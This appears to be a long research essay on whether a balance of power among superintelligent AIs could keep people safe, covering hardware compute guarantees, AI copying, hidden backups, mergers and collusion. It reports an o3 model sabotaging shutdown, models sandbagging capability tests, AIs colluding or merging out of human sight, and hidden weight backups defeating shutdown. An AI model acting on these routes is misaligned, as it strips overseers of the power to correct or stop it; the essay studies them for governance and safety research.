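Governments could get some of this information from the chips that AIs run on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which monitors the data going in and out and can sign statements about it. A government could then prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing how it trained the model. If anyone broke into the case, the device would erase the secret key it needs to sign statements. The second processor could also enforce rules, which several states could set jointly. For example, the processor might stop the chip from working unless its owner installed an update every three months.

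Petrie and colleagues suggest three ways to protect a balance of power. A leading state could let a rival run the leader's best model on the rival's own sealed chips. The rival could use the model in private but not copy or alter it, and the leader could not take it back. This would be a modern version of the "compensation" in land that European states once gave each other. A state could also prove that its AI lacked certain dangerous abilities. Chips could be designed to block a large training run until several states had approved it, which would apply the concert's rule about territory to computing power.

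Hostile governments would have to trust the device itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one solution. Each of two rival blocs would supply its own version of the second processor, and the chip would shut down if the two versions produced different results. This might raise the cost of the security from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, provided that the blocs did not collude.

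Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 rigged chips. But they would miss a single rigged chip 999 times in 1,000, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised chip may be enough to steal a powerful model. They would add several other layers of checks.

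Proving that an AI lacks an ability is harder still, because its developer may have trained it to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. They also want the cases around the chips to withstand attacks by states. That may not be enough against a superintelligent system that runs on those chips and has an incentive to defeat the cases.

### The proposals of late 2026

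AI companies have begun to discuss rules of their own. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their reason, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, was that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if its makers gave it the right goals. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

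Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports Altman and Brockman's argument that cautious companies will fall behind unless the rules are shared. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

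They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores, for reasons that would have been familiar to the diplomats of 1815. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he admitted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

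Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He also pointed out that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Under a limit on perplexity alone, companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, or use the delay to find better training methods.

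Anthropic has also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AIs more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations about the same access as the company's internal risk teams. If its competitors did the same, this would partly settle who checks compliance.

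All these proposals are for agreements among human-run firms. Their executives can meet, governments can enforce their agreements, and no firm can destroy another in a month. If the firms agree on limits, that will be good evidence that human rivals can restrain themselves, but much weaker evidence that their AIs would do so if left to themselves.

### Concert or collusion

A concert of powers can look like collusion from outside. Klinger's *200 Years After the Congress of Vienna* describes how Austria, Russia, Prussia and Britain directed the Congress behind closed doors, then presented their decisions to France, Spain and the rest for ratification. The private talks that helped the powers avoid war also let them decide the fate of smaller nations. AIs that talked as frankly as Jervis recommends could avoid war with each other, but they could also agree to divide the world among themselves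 and leave nothing for people.

Whether an agreement among AIs is a concert or collusion depends on what it does to those outside it. An agreement to limit how fast each AI could grow would be a concert if people could read and refuse the terms, and if each AI remained free to tell people when another misbehaved. A secret agreement, or one that punished an AI for informing people, would be collusion even if it prevented a war, because people would be relying on a rivalry that no longer existed.

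Where AIs serve governments, ministers could sign the agreement themselves, as the envoys did in London. But an agreement between superintelligent systems might be far too complicated for a minister to check alone, and the only advisers able to explain it might be the AIs that negotiated it.

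## What changes when a power can copy itself

Theories of great-power rivalry assume that observers can count the states involved, and that states grow slowly, partly because a child takes about eighteen years to become a soldier. They also assume that a state's leaders can attend to only a few problems at once, that a rival can imitate a state but not duplicate it, and that a state that loses its independence seldom regains it. An AI may differ from a state in all these ways, because anyone with its weights and enough chips can start another copy.

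### How many powers a million copies make

If a company runs a million copies of one model and they all do what it tells them, they count as one power. But copies of the same model can also belong to different powers. If two hostile states each run the model on their own chips, and it obeys both, the copies count as two powers, as two armies with the same rifle would, because they will plan attacks on each other.

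Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) complain in *Counting (on) large language models* that much writing about these systems assumes an answer to how they should be counted without offering a method. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that the answer isn't obvious because an AI might regard itself as one running copy, as the weights, as the character it presents to users, or as a whole family of models.

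In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count AI agents by shared goals. They want the law to deter AI agents directly, so they need to know which agents a punishment would affect. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose Anna gets the blame for anything either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes. The law should then treat them as one agent and punish both. The same reasoning applies to threats between powers. Destroying one data centre would hardly deter copies that count the surviving copies' success as their own.

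Shared goals need a strict definition, because allies share goals too. Britain and the United States both wanted to defeat Germany in 1942, but Britain would not have dissolved itself to free resources for the Americans. A copy that fully shares another's goals loses nothing by switching itself off so that the other can use its chips. This suggests that two systems belong to one power if each would give up its hardware to the other whenever that served their goals better.

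| Case | Counting models | Counting controllers | Counting by shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs a million obedient copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A company combines three developers' obedient models | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two hostile states run one obedient model | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two hostile states run one model whose copies secretly share a goal of their own | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A million uncontrolled copies each put their own success first | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

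The fourth case is the best argument for counting by goals, because each government would wrongly believe it had a weapon against the other. Arbel and colleagues give a reason to take the last case seriously. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it, and an AI trained to be helpful might likewise want to do the helping itself.

If a million copies each had a millionth of the chips, they would not be a million powers in any useful sense, so the rule also needs a measure of strength. The obvious measure is how much hardware a group could keep running if others tried to cut it off. By this measure, two hostile states that rent a model running in its developer's data centres would each have little strength of their own, because the developer could switch off either state's copies.

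The rule's main weakness is that nobody can observe goals directly. Two copies may behave alike while wanting different things. Control is easier to check, so a sensible outsider would first find out who controls the chips, then look for evidence that the copies might disobey. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, though the message may just have made shutdown sound more like death.

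An AI's idea of what it belongs to may also change easily. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI to identify with a larger or smaller unit can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. An AI's owner might therefore be able to divide it by editing a paragraph of instructions, whereas the emperor Charles V had to abdicate to divide the Habsburg lands between his son and his brother.

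### Growth at the speed of hardware

Copying a trained model is quick, but running each copy takes chips and electricity. If a copy needs ten chips, an AI with a million chips can run 100,000 copies, and storing a million more copies of its files would not make it stronger. Arbel and colleagues treat computing power as a hard constraint on any AI's goals. More computing power allows more copies, longer reasoning and more memory, and without any the AI cannot run.

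An AI could surprise its rivals with the chips it already had. If it used 80 per cent of them to serve customers, it could switch those to a conflict within the hour and have five times as many copies working on the conflict as the other 20 per cent could run. It could do this only once, and the customers would notice. Better software might also fit more copies onto each chip. Apart from these two methods, an AI's strength could grow no faster than its hardware, and large data centres are slow to build and hard to hide. This limit is probably the best reason to expect that copying alone would not put one AI far ahead of the rest.

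New hardware becomes useful much faster than new territory did, because a data centre can have a full staff of experts on the day it opens. *AI will multiply* adds that by copying itself, an AI avoids having to design a successor that shares its goals. But extra copies may bring diminishing returns, since 10,000 copies of one mathematician may all try the same idea first.

### Attention without a cabinet

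Deutsch and Singer's argument about limited attention could treat the minimum attention a conflict needs as a fixed share of a government's total, because all leaders have about the same number of hours in a day. For an AI, it makes more sense to treat that minimum as a number of copies.

Suppose 1,000 copies can run a hostile campaign against one rival, and the world's chips can run a million copies, divided equally among the powers. In the earlier example, 12 powers were enough to leave too little attention for any conflict. Here, each of 12 powers could devote about 7,600 copies to every rival. Attention would run short only with 33 or more powers, or 317 if the world's hardware grew a hundredfold. Adding powers can therefore still make attention scarce, but the number needed rises as hardware grows.

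An AI that can copy itself could assign a copy to each rival. That copy could read everything the rival published and remember every past dispute, so it would be less likely to mistake a military exercise for an attack. But governments sometimes avoid quarrels by accident because they are too busy to answer minor insults, and an AI with enough copies to answer every insult would lose that protection.

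An AI that copies itself can add observers more easily than it can add decision-makers. If one coordinating copy must approve every serious step, disputes will have to wait for its attention as they did for a minister's, although it will get through them faster. If each copy can act alone, the AI must trust all of them. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a one in a thousand chance per year of ordering an unjustified attack. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 63 per cent. Identical copies might make the same mistake in the same circumstances, in which case unjustified attacks would occur on fewer occasions, but with more attacks each time.

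### Theft and entry

Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union took four years to test one of its own. Someone who steals an AI's weights gets the finished product, though not the chips to run it on.

Suppose a power's strength is its number of chips multiplied by the quality of its model. A has 100 units of chips and a model of quality 4, so its strength is 400. B has 80 units of chips and a model of quality 1, so its strength is 80. If B steals A's model, B's strength rises to 320, and its share of their combined strength rises from 17 per cent to 44. If B had only 2 units of chips, the theft would raise its strength from 2 to 8, which is still negligible next to A's 400. Theft immediately gives a rival strength comparable to the victim's only if the rival already has comparable hardware.

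A jump of nearly 28 percentage points is about four times the jump that started a preventive war in the earlier worked example, so A might attack if it expected the theft. But A might never learn of the theft, because its own copy of the weights would still be in place.

Waltz compared the great powers to industries that stay stable partly because newcomers cannot afford to enter. Copying a model removes the cost of developing it but not the cost of the chips, so a company that already owned large data centres for other purposes could become a power soon after obtaining the weights. Such newcomers could help preserve a balance, as newcomers did in Europe, but they would also make it harder to maintain the small, settled group of powers that Waltz valued.

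A thief could also use a stolen copy for practice. *The Artificial Self* describes how a person can roll back a conversation after an AI refuses a request and try again, learning from each attempt while the AI starts afresh. A rival with the weights could rehearse a negotiation 10,000 times, then make the real system only the offer that worked best. This might prevent some of the wars that Fearon attributed to private information, because the thief would know roughly how little its victim would accept, but the victim would get worse terms. The victim could protect itself by storing important memories separately from its weights, or by following a fixed policy that reveals little in each exchange, as *The Artificial Self* suggests for AIs that others can reset.

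### Hidden backups

Poland lost its independence in 1795 and did not regain it until 1918. A defeated AI could return within hours if one copy of its weights survived and could be run on idle chips. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each hidden backup, independently of the others. It would have a 35 per cent chance of finding all the backups if there were ten, and about a 0.5 per cent chance if there were fifty.

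Backups should discourage an AI from striking first to eliminate its rivals for good, but only if a surviving copy could soon get hold of enough chips to run and do damage, perhaps from an ally. An attacker that captured nearly all the world's chips could tolerate a few hidden copies as long as it guarded the chips indefinitely. This would give it a reason to control every large computer, including those that people depend on.

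The ability to survive defeat might also make an AI bolder, because it could try again after a failed gamble. Its surrender would be hard to prove. A defeated state can hand over its fortresses and let inspectors in, but nobody can show that no copy of a file exists anywhere. The winner might keep fighting for fear that the loser would return, which is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon and Powell described. People who wanted to shut down a dangerous AI would have the same difficulty confirming that no copies remained.

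### Shared flaws

Qin's bribes worked on particular officials at the Wei court and might have failed with others. A message that turned one copy of an AI against its owner might turn them all, since copies with the same weights respond to the same input in much the same way. The owner could also repair every copy at once if it found the flaw first.

Using models from several developers should reduce this danger, but probably by less than the number of developers suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from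 different companies. If that trend continued, superintelligent systems might share most of their weaknesses, even if they had few.

Other work finds the same pattern in quite different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77; for human forecasters, the figure is usually 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of fifteen models gave the right answer. A majority vote of all fifteen was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining programs written by five models gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed.

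Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether choosing varied models reduces errors. They measured how well a compression program could shrink pairs of models' answers to open-ended questions together, assuming that similar processes leave similar patterns in text. Pairs that differed more by this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. When groups of five models voted, the most varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the improvement was small partly because the 38 models they tested, from 20 providers, varied so little.

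*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the 2025 study, challenges much of this evidence. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and two models always get them right, while each independently misses 60 per cent of the hard ones. Each model misses 30 per cent overall, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both will miss the same question 9 per cent of the time. They actually do so 18 per cent of the time, although they share no flaw. When Jo and colleagues allowed for how difficult each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs became slightly less alike than chance would predict.

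But they also found that the result depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when compared only with each other, because the calculation treated the questions they all missed as hard. Their similarity appeared once other companies' models were added. This method would not find a blind spot that every model shared.

A trick may fool every model because the models are too alike or because the trick is very good. An attacker might not care which, but defenders should, because more variety helps only in the first case. A blind spot that all the AIs share may be fairly safe from all of them, since none will think of looking there. The danger would then come from a newcomer built differently, or from people. None of these studies tested AIs attacking one another, so they are only indirect evidence about how many rivals one weakness could disable.

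### Copies that drift apart

Copies may not stay alike. If one copy runs a port for ten years while another designs weapons, they will have different memories and skills, and perhaps different loyalties. *The Pando Problem* points out that further training can turn one base model into several distinct characters. Even a single set of weights may behave like more than one agent. If a model is trained one way when it writes code and another way when it criticises code, and can tell which it is doing, *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* suggests thinking of the writer and the critic as two agents.

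A commenter on *The Artificial Self* doubts that copies would cooperate when their tasks conflict. Copies work together now largely because someone has given them the same job, and a customer's shopping agent has no obvious reason to share its secrets with a shop's sales agent. This is a fair objection to counting a million copies as one power merely because they started with the same weights. However, hundreds of agents joined an attack in 2026 that, as Tieman and Markou note, no operator had authorized.

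An AI could prevent its copies from drifting by restoring each one from a master version every night, but the copies would forget what they had learned that day. It could instead merge their memories, but that might spread whatever had corrupted one of them. Or it could limit what each copy can do. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI that holds a master key and gives its copies lesser ones, so that one copy can inspect a network but not change it, and another can spend up to $100. The law would require banks to honour these keys. Where no law binds competing powers, the chips themselves would have to reject orders that came without the right key.

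Arbel and colleagues expect groups that share control carelessly to lose their resources to systems with other goals, until most of the remaining groups are coherent. If so, the number of powers might settle well below the number of copies. But if a group stays coherent by keeping its copies identical, one flaw could disable them all. If an AI instead let its copies differ enough to survive such a flaw, some of them might want the chips for themselves, and the number of powers would rise without anyone building a new AI.

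## What changes when rivals can merge

In a merger, two or more AIs replace themselves with one that pursues an agreed mix of their goals. This can reduce the number of powers without anyone losing a war, which would defeat the first premise of the argument. States have occasionally done something similar, but AIs might do it faster and more completely.

### Trade or merge

The case for merging goes back to *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which starts from two companies that want to work together. They can trade, but then they must bargain, enforce contracts, and miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but leaves the new company relying on people whose interests differ from its own. Two AIs could avoid that problem too, by building a third AI that wanted exactly what they had agreed on and transferring everything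 they owned to it. Each would have to check the new AI only once, while it was being built. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

Suppose A and B dispute control of everything, with a total value of 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy a fifth of the total. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. They could instead keep an armed peace, in which each uses 5 per cent of the total to deter the other and they split the rest 60–40. Or they could build a successor that devotes 60 per cent of everything to A's goals and 40 per cent to B's.

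| | Worth to A | Worth to B | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Armed peace | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Merger | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

A treaty could set the same 60–40 split, but whichever side later grew stronger could break it. A successor would remove this commitment problem, because neither A nor B would still exist to break the agreement.

### What a mix of goals means

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what form such a mix must take. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, set out his assumptions. A, B and the successor each give every outcome a number, called its utility, and choose the option with the highest average utility, counting each outcome by its probability. They all agree on the probabilities. And whenever A and B are both indifferent between two options, the successor is indifferent too. It follows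 that the successor's utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B.

Suppose the successor has no fixed weights. One day it gives up 3 units of benefit to A to gain 1 for B, and the next day it gives up 3 of B's to gain 1 for A. Both are now 2 units worse off than if it had done nothing. With equal weights, it would have refused both trades. If B's weight were four times A's, it would have made only the first. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* similarly warns that an AI meant to serve everyone can make a choice that is bad for all of them if it combines their preferences without fixed weights.

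How the successor divides resources depends on the weights and on how much A and B value additional resources. If every unit of resources is worth the same to A as to B, a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will spend everything on A's goals, because each unit spent on them adds more to the weighted sum. The same weights produce a 60–40 split if each AI gains equally from every doubling of its resources. In other cases, A and B could write the split into the successor's instructions, or draw lots to decide whose goals it would pursue.

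### Rivals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result does not hold when the two sides have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet to an even split, although neither cares about the colour. No robot that gives fixed weights to their utilities can deliver it.

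Critch and Russell prove that an efficient robot with more than one owner must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the robot then observed. For example, if Alice and Bob start with equal weights and Alice thought a cake was nine times as likely to be red as Bob did, her weight becomes nine times his when the robot sees that the cake is red.

Many small differences could have the same effect on a merged AI. Suppose it starts with weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and A had given each of the next ten developments a 60 per cent chance, while B had given each 50 per cent. A's weight would grow to about 90 per cent of the total. B accepted these terms because it expected its own forecasts to do better. A state that lost this badly under a treaty might repudiate it, but B couldn't, because it would no longer exist.

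Gilboa and colleagues doubt that agreement based on contradictory beliefs should count. They imagine two men who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he is more than 83 per cent sure of winning, and they cannot both be right. Gilboa and colleagues would require a group to follow its members' unanimous preference only when the members also agree on the probabilities. They show that the group must then average its members' beliefs as well as their utilities. Dai's 2008 definition of a merger also averages both. With equal weights, a group using this rule would call off the duel, but it would also cut the cake in half, leaving Alice and Bob each expecting 20 instead of the 27 they would expect from the bet. AIs bargaining for themselves would probably choose the bet.

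Two rivals considering a merger could settle many disagreements by pooling their evidence first, though neither would want to reveal its best secrets to a rival that might still reject the merger. Agreement may not be enough if they agree only on a set of possible probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the unanimity rule conflicts with respecting people's tastes even when they all accept the same set.

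### Checking the successor and handing over the chips

Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI while it was being built than to prove what code an existing one was running. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Building the new AI together would partly solve this problem, since both sides would see every step. But Gatlen objects in *AI 2027 response* that a weaker AI might watch every step and still not understand the design. The weaker side would want better terms to make up for that risk.

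In the worked example, suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A has rigged the successor to ignore B's goals. A 40 per cent share is then worth only 0.28 to B, less than the 0.32 it expects from fighting. A could raise its offer to at most 52 per cent, because beyond that it would prefer war. Once B puts the chance of a trick above about 38 per cent, no offer can satisfy both. So a large gap in ability could prevent a merger even if the stronger AI were honest.

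The two sides also have to hand over their resources without leaving either vulnerable. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes one way they might do this. An American and a Chinese superintelligence design a joint successor, Consensus-1, and both countries gradually move their computers over to it. If one country breaks the deal when the move is 30 per cent complete, it must fight the new systems on its own chips as well as everything the other country has. If the two countries started with equal numbers of chips, the one that cheated would have 35 per cent of the total, and the other country and the new systems would together have 65 per cent.

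If A instead started with 60 per cent of the chips and B with 40, A would lose its lead once it had converted a sixth of its chips. B would therefore be most at risk at the start, but no more than before the deal, provided the successor worked as designed. Either side could hide a data centre, and in the scenario the treaty-bound systems have to search for hidden ones.

The handover could also be disruptive. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs agree that one will get half of outer space and the others a quarter each, and they design an enforcer to hold them to it. The enforcer's chips take nearly a year to manufacture, and for the first few months governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power to prevent cheating. This is fiction, and its author allows that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed.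 But he first tried an ending with no enforcer and could not make it work, which suggests that a promise alone would not have held.

Dai also considered AIs that cannot build a joint successor but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could adopt a common goal if a trusted third party confirmed that each had really done so. This might continue until only two blocs were left, with no third party to confirm a further merger. The result would be the two-power world that Waltz preferred.

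### Whether there are goals to combine

Combining two AIs' goals in a weighted sum requires a utility function for each, and current AIs don't store their goals separately from the rest of the system. Gatlen argues that a model's values are bound up with its whole design, and estimates a roughly 90 per cent chance that extracting them from the scenario's leading AI and transplanting them accurately would take more than a year. Although this estimate is a guess about an imaginary system, the difficulty is real, and two AIs might find it quicker to fight than to identify both sets of goals.

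They might not need to write their goals down, though. If each could isolate the part of its network that rates outcomes, the successor could average the two ratings. They could also train the successor to obey a written treaty, as *AI 2027* suggests, which would only require knowing how to make a new AI reliably follow a text. Both methods assume they know how to give a superintelligent system the goals its makers intend, which human developers have not learned to do.

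Rival AIs could hold a lottery rather than combine their goals. Gatlen imagines a conflict with a 50 per cent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 per cent chance that the stronger wins and a 10 per cent chance that the weaker does. If they instead drew lots, with an 80 per cent chance for the stronger and 20 per cent for the weaker, and deleted the loser, both would double their chances of taking control. But nobody could make the loser submit, and the same objection applies to Powell's coin toss.

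AIs that answer to people face another obstacle to merging. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out in 2019 that an AI designed to let people correct it or switch it off could hardly merge with one that was not. The merged AI would have to let the first AI's owners switch it off, and the second AI would have no reason to agree to that. An AI under human control might therefore be shut out of mergers and lose ground to rivals that could merge. Governments could negotiate a merger of their own AIs, but ministers would then have to give up a weapon they controlled for one they shared.

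### Agreeing on the weights

Even rivals who trusted each other would have to divide the gains. In the example, any share for A between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both better off than war. Dividing everything in proportion to strength gives A 0.60. An equal split of what they save by not fighting gives A 0.58 and B 0.42. Both rules seem fair, and each AI would prefer the one that favours it. If A insisted on at least 0.65 and B on at least 0.42, their demands would total 1.07 and there would be no deal.

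If the weights depend on strength, each side also has a reason to arm before it bargains. Suppose A can raise its chance of winning to 0.7 by spending 5 per cent of the total on weapons. A would then get 0.7 of the remaining 0.95, or about 0.67, instead of 0.60. If B does the same and restores the old odds, they divide 0.9 instead of 1. They could avoid this loss by merging before either arms, on terms that reflect the likely outcome of the arms race.

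Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that bargaining between AIs could fail catastrophically even if each AI faithfully served its owners, and that developers cannot safely leave the problem to the AIs. Critch and Russell worry that bargaining could fail earlier, when two countries cannot agree on how a shared AI should weigh their interests. The countries might then race to build separate AIs, with less time to make either safe. Critch and Russell hope that better methods of sharing an AI would make joint ownership more attractive than a race.

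Some people who expect AIs to coordinate well doubt that the AIs will merge soon. The ability to coordinate comes in degrees, and AIs might become somewhat better at it than we are long before they could combine flawlessly. People would then see power concentrating gradually and could intervene. Agents with different goals and unequal strength have also often found law and trade preferable to war, without becoming one agent. These are good reasons to doubt an immediate merger, but weaker reasons to think that several powers would last, because AIs could keep getting better at coordinating. How much warning people got would depend on how fast that ability grew and whether they could tell an ordinary agreement between AIs from the first stage of a merger.

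### Why states seldom unite

States can merge too, but they rarely choose to. In *Uniting States*, Parent (2011) calls voluntary unions "balancing coalitions of last resort", which states form only in extreme circumstances and against a common danger. Parent treats the United States and Switzerland as glaring exceptions to the rule that states never willingly give up their sovereignty.

The union of England and Scotland in 1707 resembled a merger between AIs in some ways. The two countries had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. England was at war with France and feared that Scotland might choose a different successor to Queen Anne. The English parliament threatened to block Scotland's main exports. Scotland had about a sixth of the combined population but was much poorer, and it received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, or 8 per cent. It also kept its own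 courts and church and received nearly £400,000.

The American states also bargained over how much weight each would have in their union. At the convention of 1787, the large states wanted seats in proportion to population, and the small ones wanted an equal vote for every state. They settled on one chamber of each kind. Rhode Island did not join until 1790. In 1860 and 1861, eleven southern states tried to leave, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people.

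According to Schwartz's *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (2019), Parent thinks that for states to unite voluntarily, the outside threat must be "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". Schwartz objects that Parent left out the 1958 union of Egypt and Syria, to which domestic threats and the leaders' personal interests also contributed. That union lasted only until 1961, when Syrian officers seized power in Damascus and withdrew Syria from it.

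These examples suggest why unions are rare. Rulers usually lose their positions, and the people of the old states keep their old loyalties, so a union can break up again. A successor AI could be free of old loyalties if its makers designed it correctly. An AI that cared only about its goals, not its own survival, would also give up less than a king does. These differences should make mergers easier for AIs that act for themselves, but AIs that serve governments would still need the consent of rulers and voters, who have usually refused.

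Parent's theory also suggests that if one AI pulled ahead, the others might merge, because they would share a threat and merging could be their best way to balance against it. If B, C and D merged in the earlier four-AI example, nobody would be left to free ride. The merger would stop A from dominating, but it would also create a power stronger than A.

### Three AIs and a binding deal

With three AIs, the ability to merge can leave one of them with almost nothing. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, any two can overpower the third, and fighting does no damage. Without binding deals, if A and B agree to divide C's resources, C can offer one of them a better deal. If A and B merge, C can no longer separate them this way.

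| Latest offer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree to shut out C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C offers B more | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A offers C more | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B offers A more | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

By the last line, A and B are allied against C again, and C can restart the cycle by offering B half. No split ends this cycle, because in any split at least one AI has a share that the other two can gain by taking and dividing between themselves.

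Caution can stop the cycle if losing an attack means elimination. In an earlier model that Polborn and Polborn build on, the stronger side always wins and allies can turn on each other afterwards. Suppose the strengths are now 40 for A, 35 for B and 25 for C. B and C could destroy A together, but C refuses because B would then destroy C. B refuses to join A against C because A would then destroy B. Mistrust between potential allies protects the third power, as in Wagner's account of three powers.

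A binding merger removes this protection. If B and C merge and divide everything in proportion to their strength, B gets 58 per cent, C gets 42 per cent, and neither can betray the other. Even if defeating A destroys a fifth of everything, B ends up with 47 per cent of the original total and C with 33 per cent, more than the 35 and 25 per cent they would get from a three-way merger in proportion to strength. A would expect this and might offer C better terms, and B might respond with a better offer. The bidding would end with whichever merger the AIs completed first.

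A could try to attack before B and C had finished merging, since it is stronger than either alone. A merger that took months might therefore start a war. If the merger took hours, A would face an opponent with 60 units of strength to its 40, and would be sure to lose. But B and C's successor would lose a fifth of everything in a war, so it would gain by offering A any share smaller than that to join peacefully. A would do better to accept than to fight, so it might end up with a tenth of the total despite being the strongest of the three AIs.

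The world would then have gone from three powers to one without a war, and people might not object. In *AI 2027*, the United States ceremoniously replaces its old AI with Consensus-1, believing that the new system wants both America and China to flourish. In fact, the American and Chinese AIs have given it a compromise between their own goals, and it has no rival by the time anyone could find out.

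## What changes when rivals can collude

AIs can stop competing without merging. They collude when they stay separate but act together at the expense of somebody who relies on their rivalry. For example, two builders collude if they secretly agree on their bids for a new school, because the council invited both bids expecting the builders to compete on price.

A concert of powers becomes collusion if its members use it to settle matters at the expense of people who count on them to disagree. An alliance against a common enemy is not collusion, because the enemy never relied on the allies to quarrel. A merger may hurt the same people as collusion, but it leaves no separate members who could back out, whereas each member of a colluding group may do better by betraying the rest. Waltz thought the ability to collude made small groups of powers more stable, but it could hurt people who rely on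 AIs to police each other.

### How many firms can keep a cartel going

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and every customer buys from the cheapest. If they all keep the price high, they share a profit of 1 per period, so each gets 1/n. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes almost the whole profit for one period. The others then end cooperation for good, and competition leaves nobody with any profit. If each firm values next period's profit at d times this period's, colluding is worth (1/n)/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 1. Collusion therefore holds if

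d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

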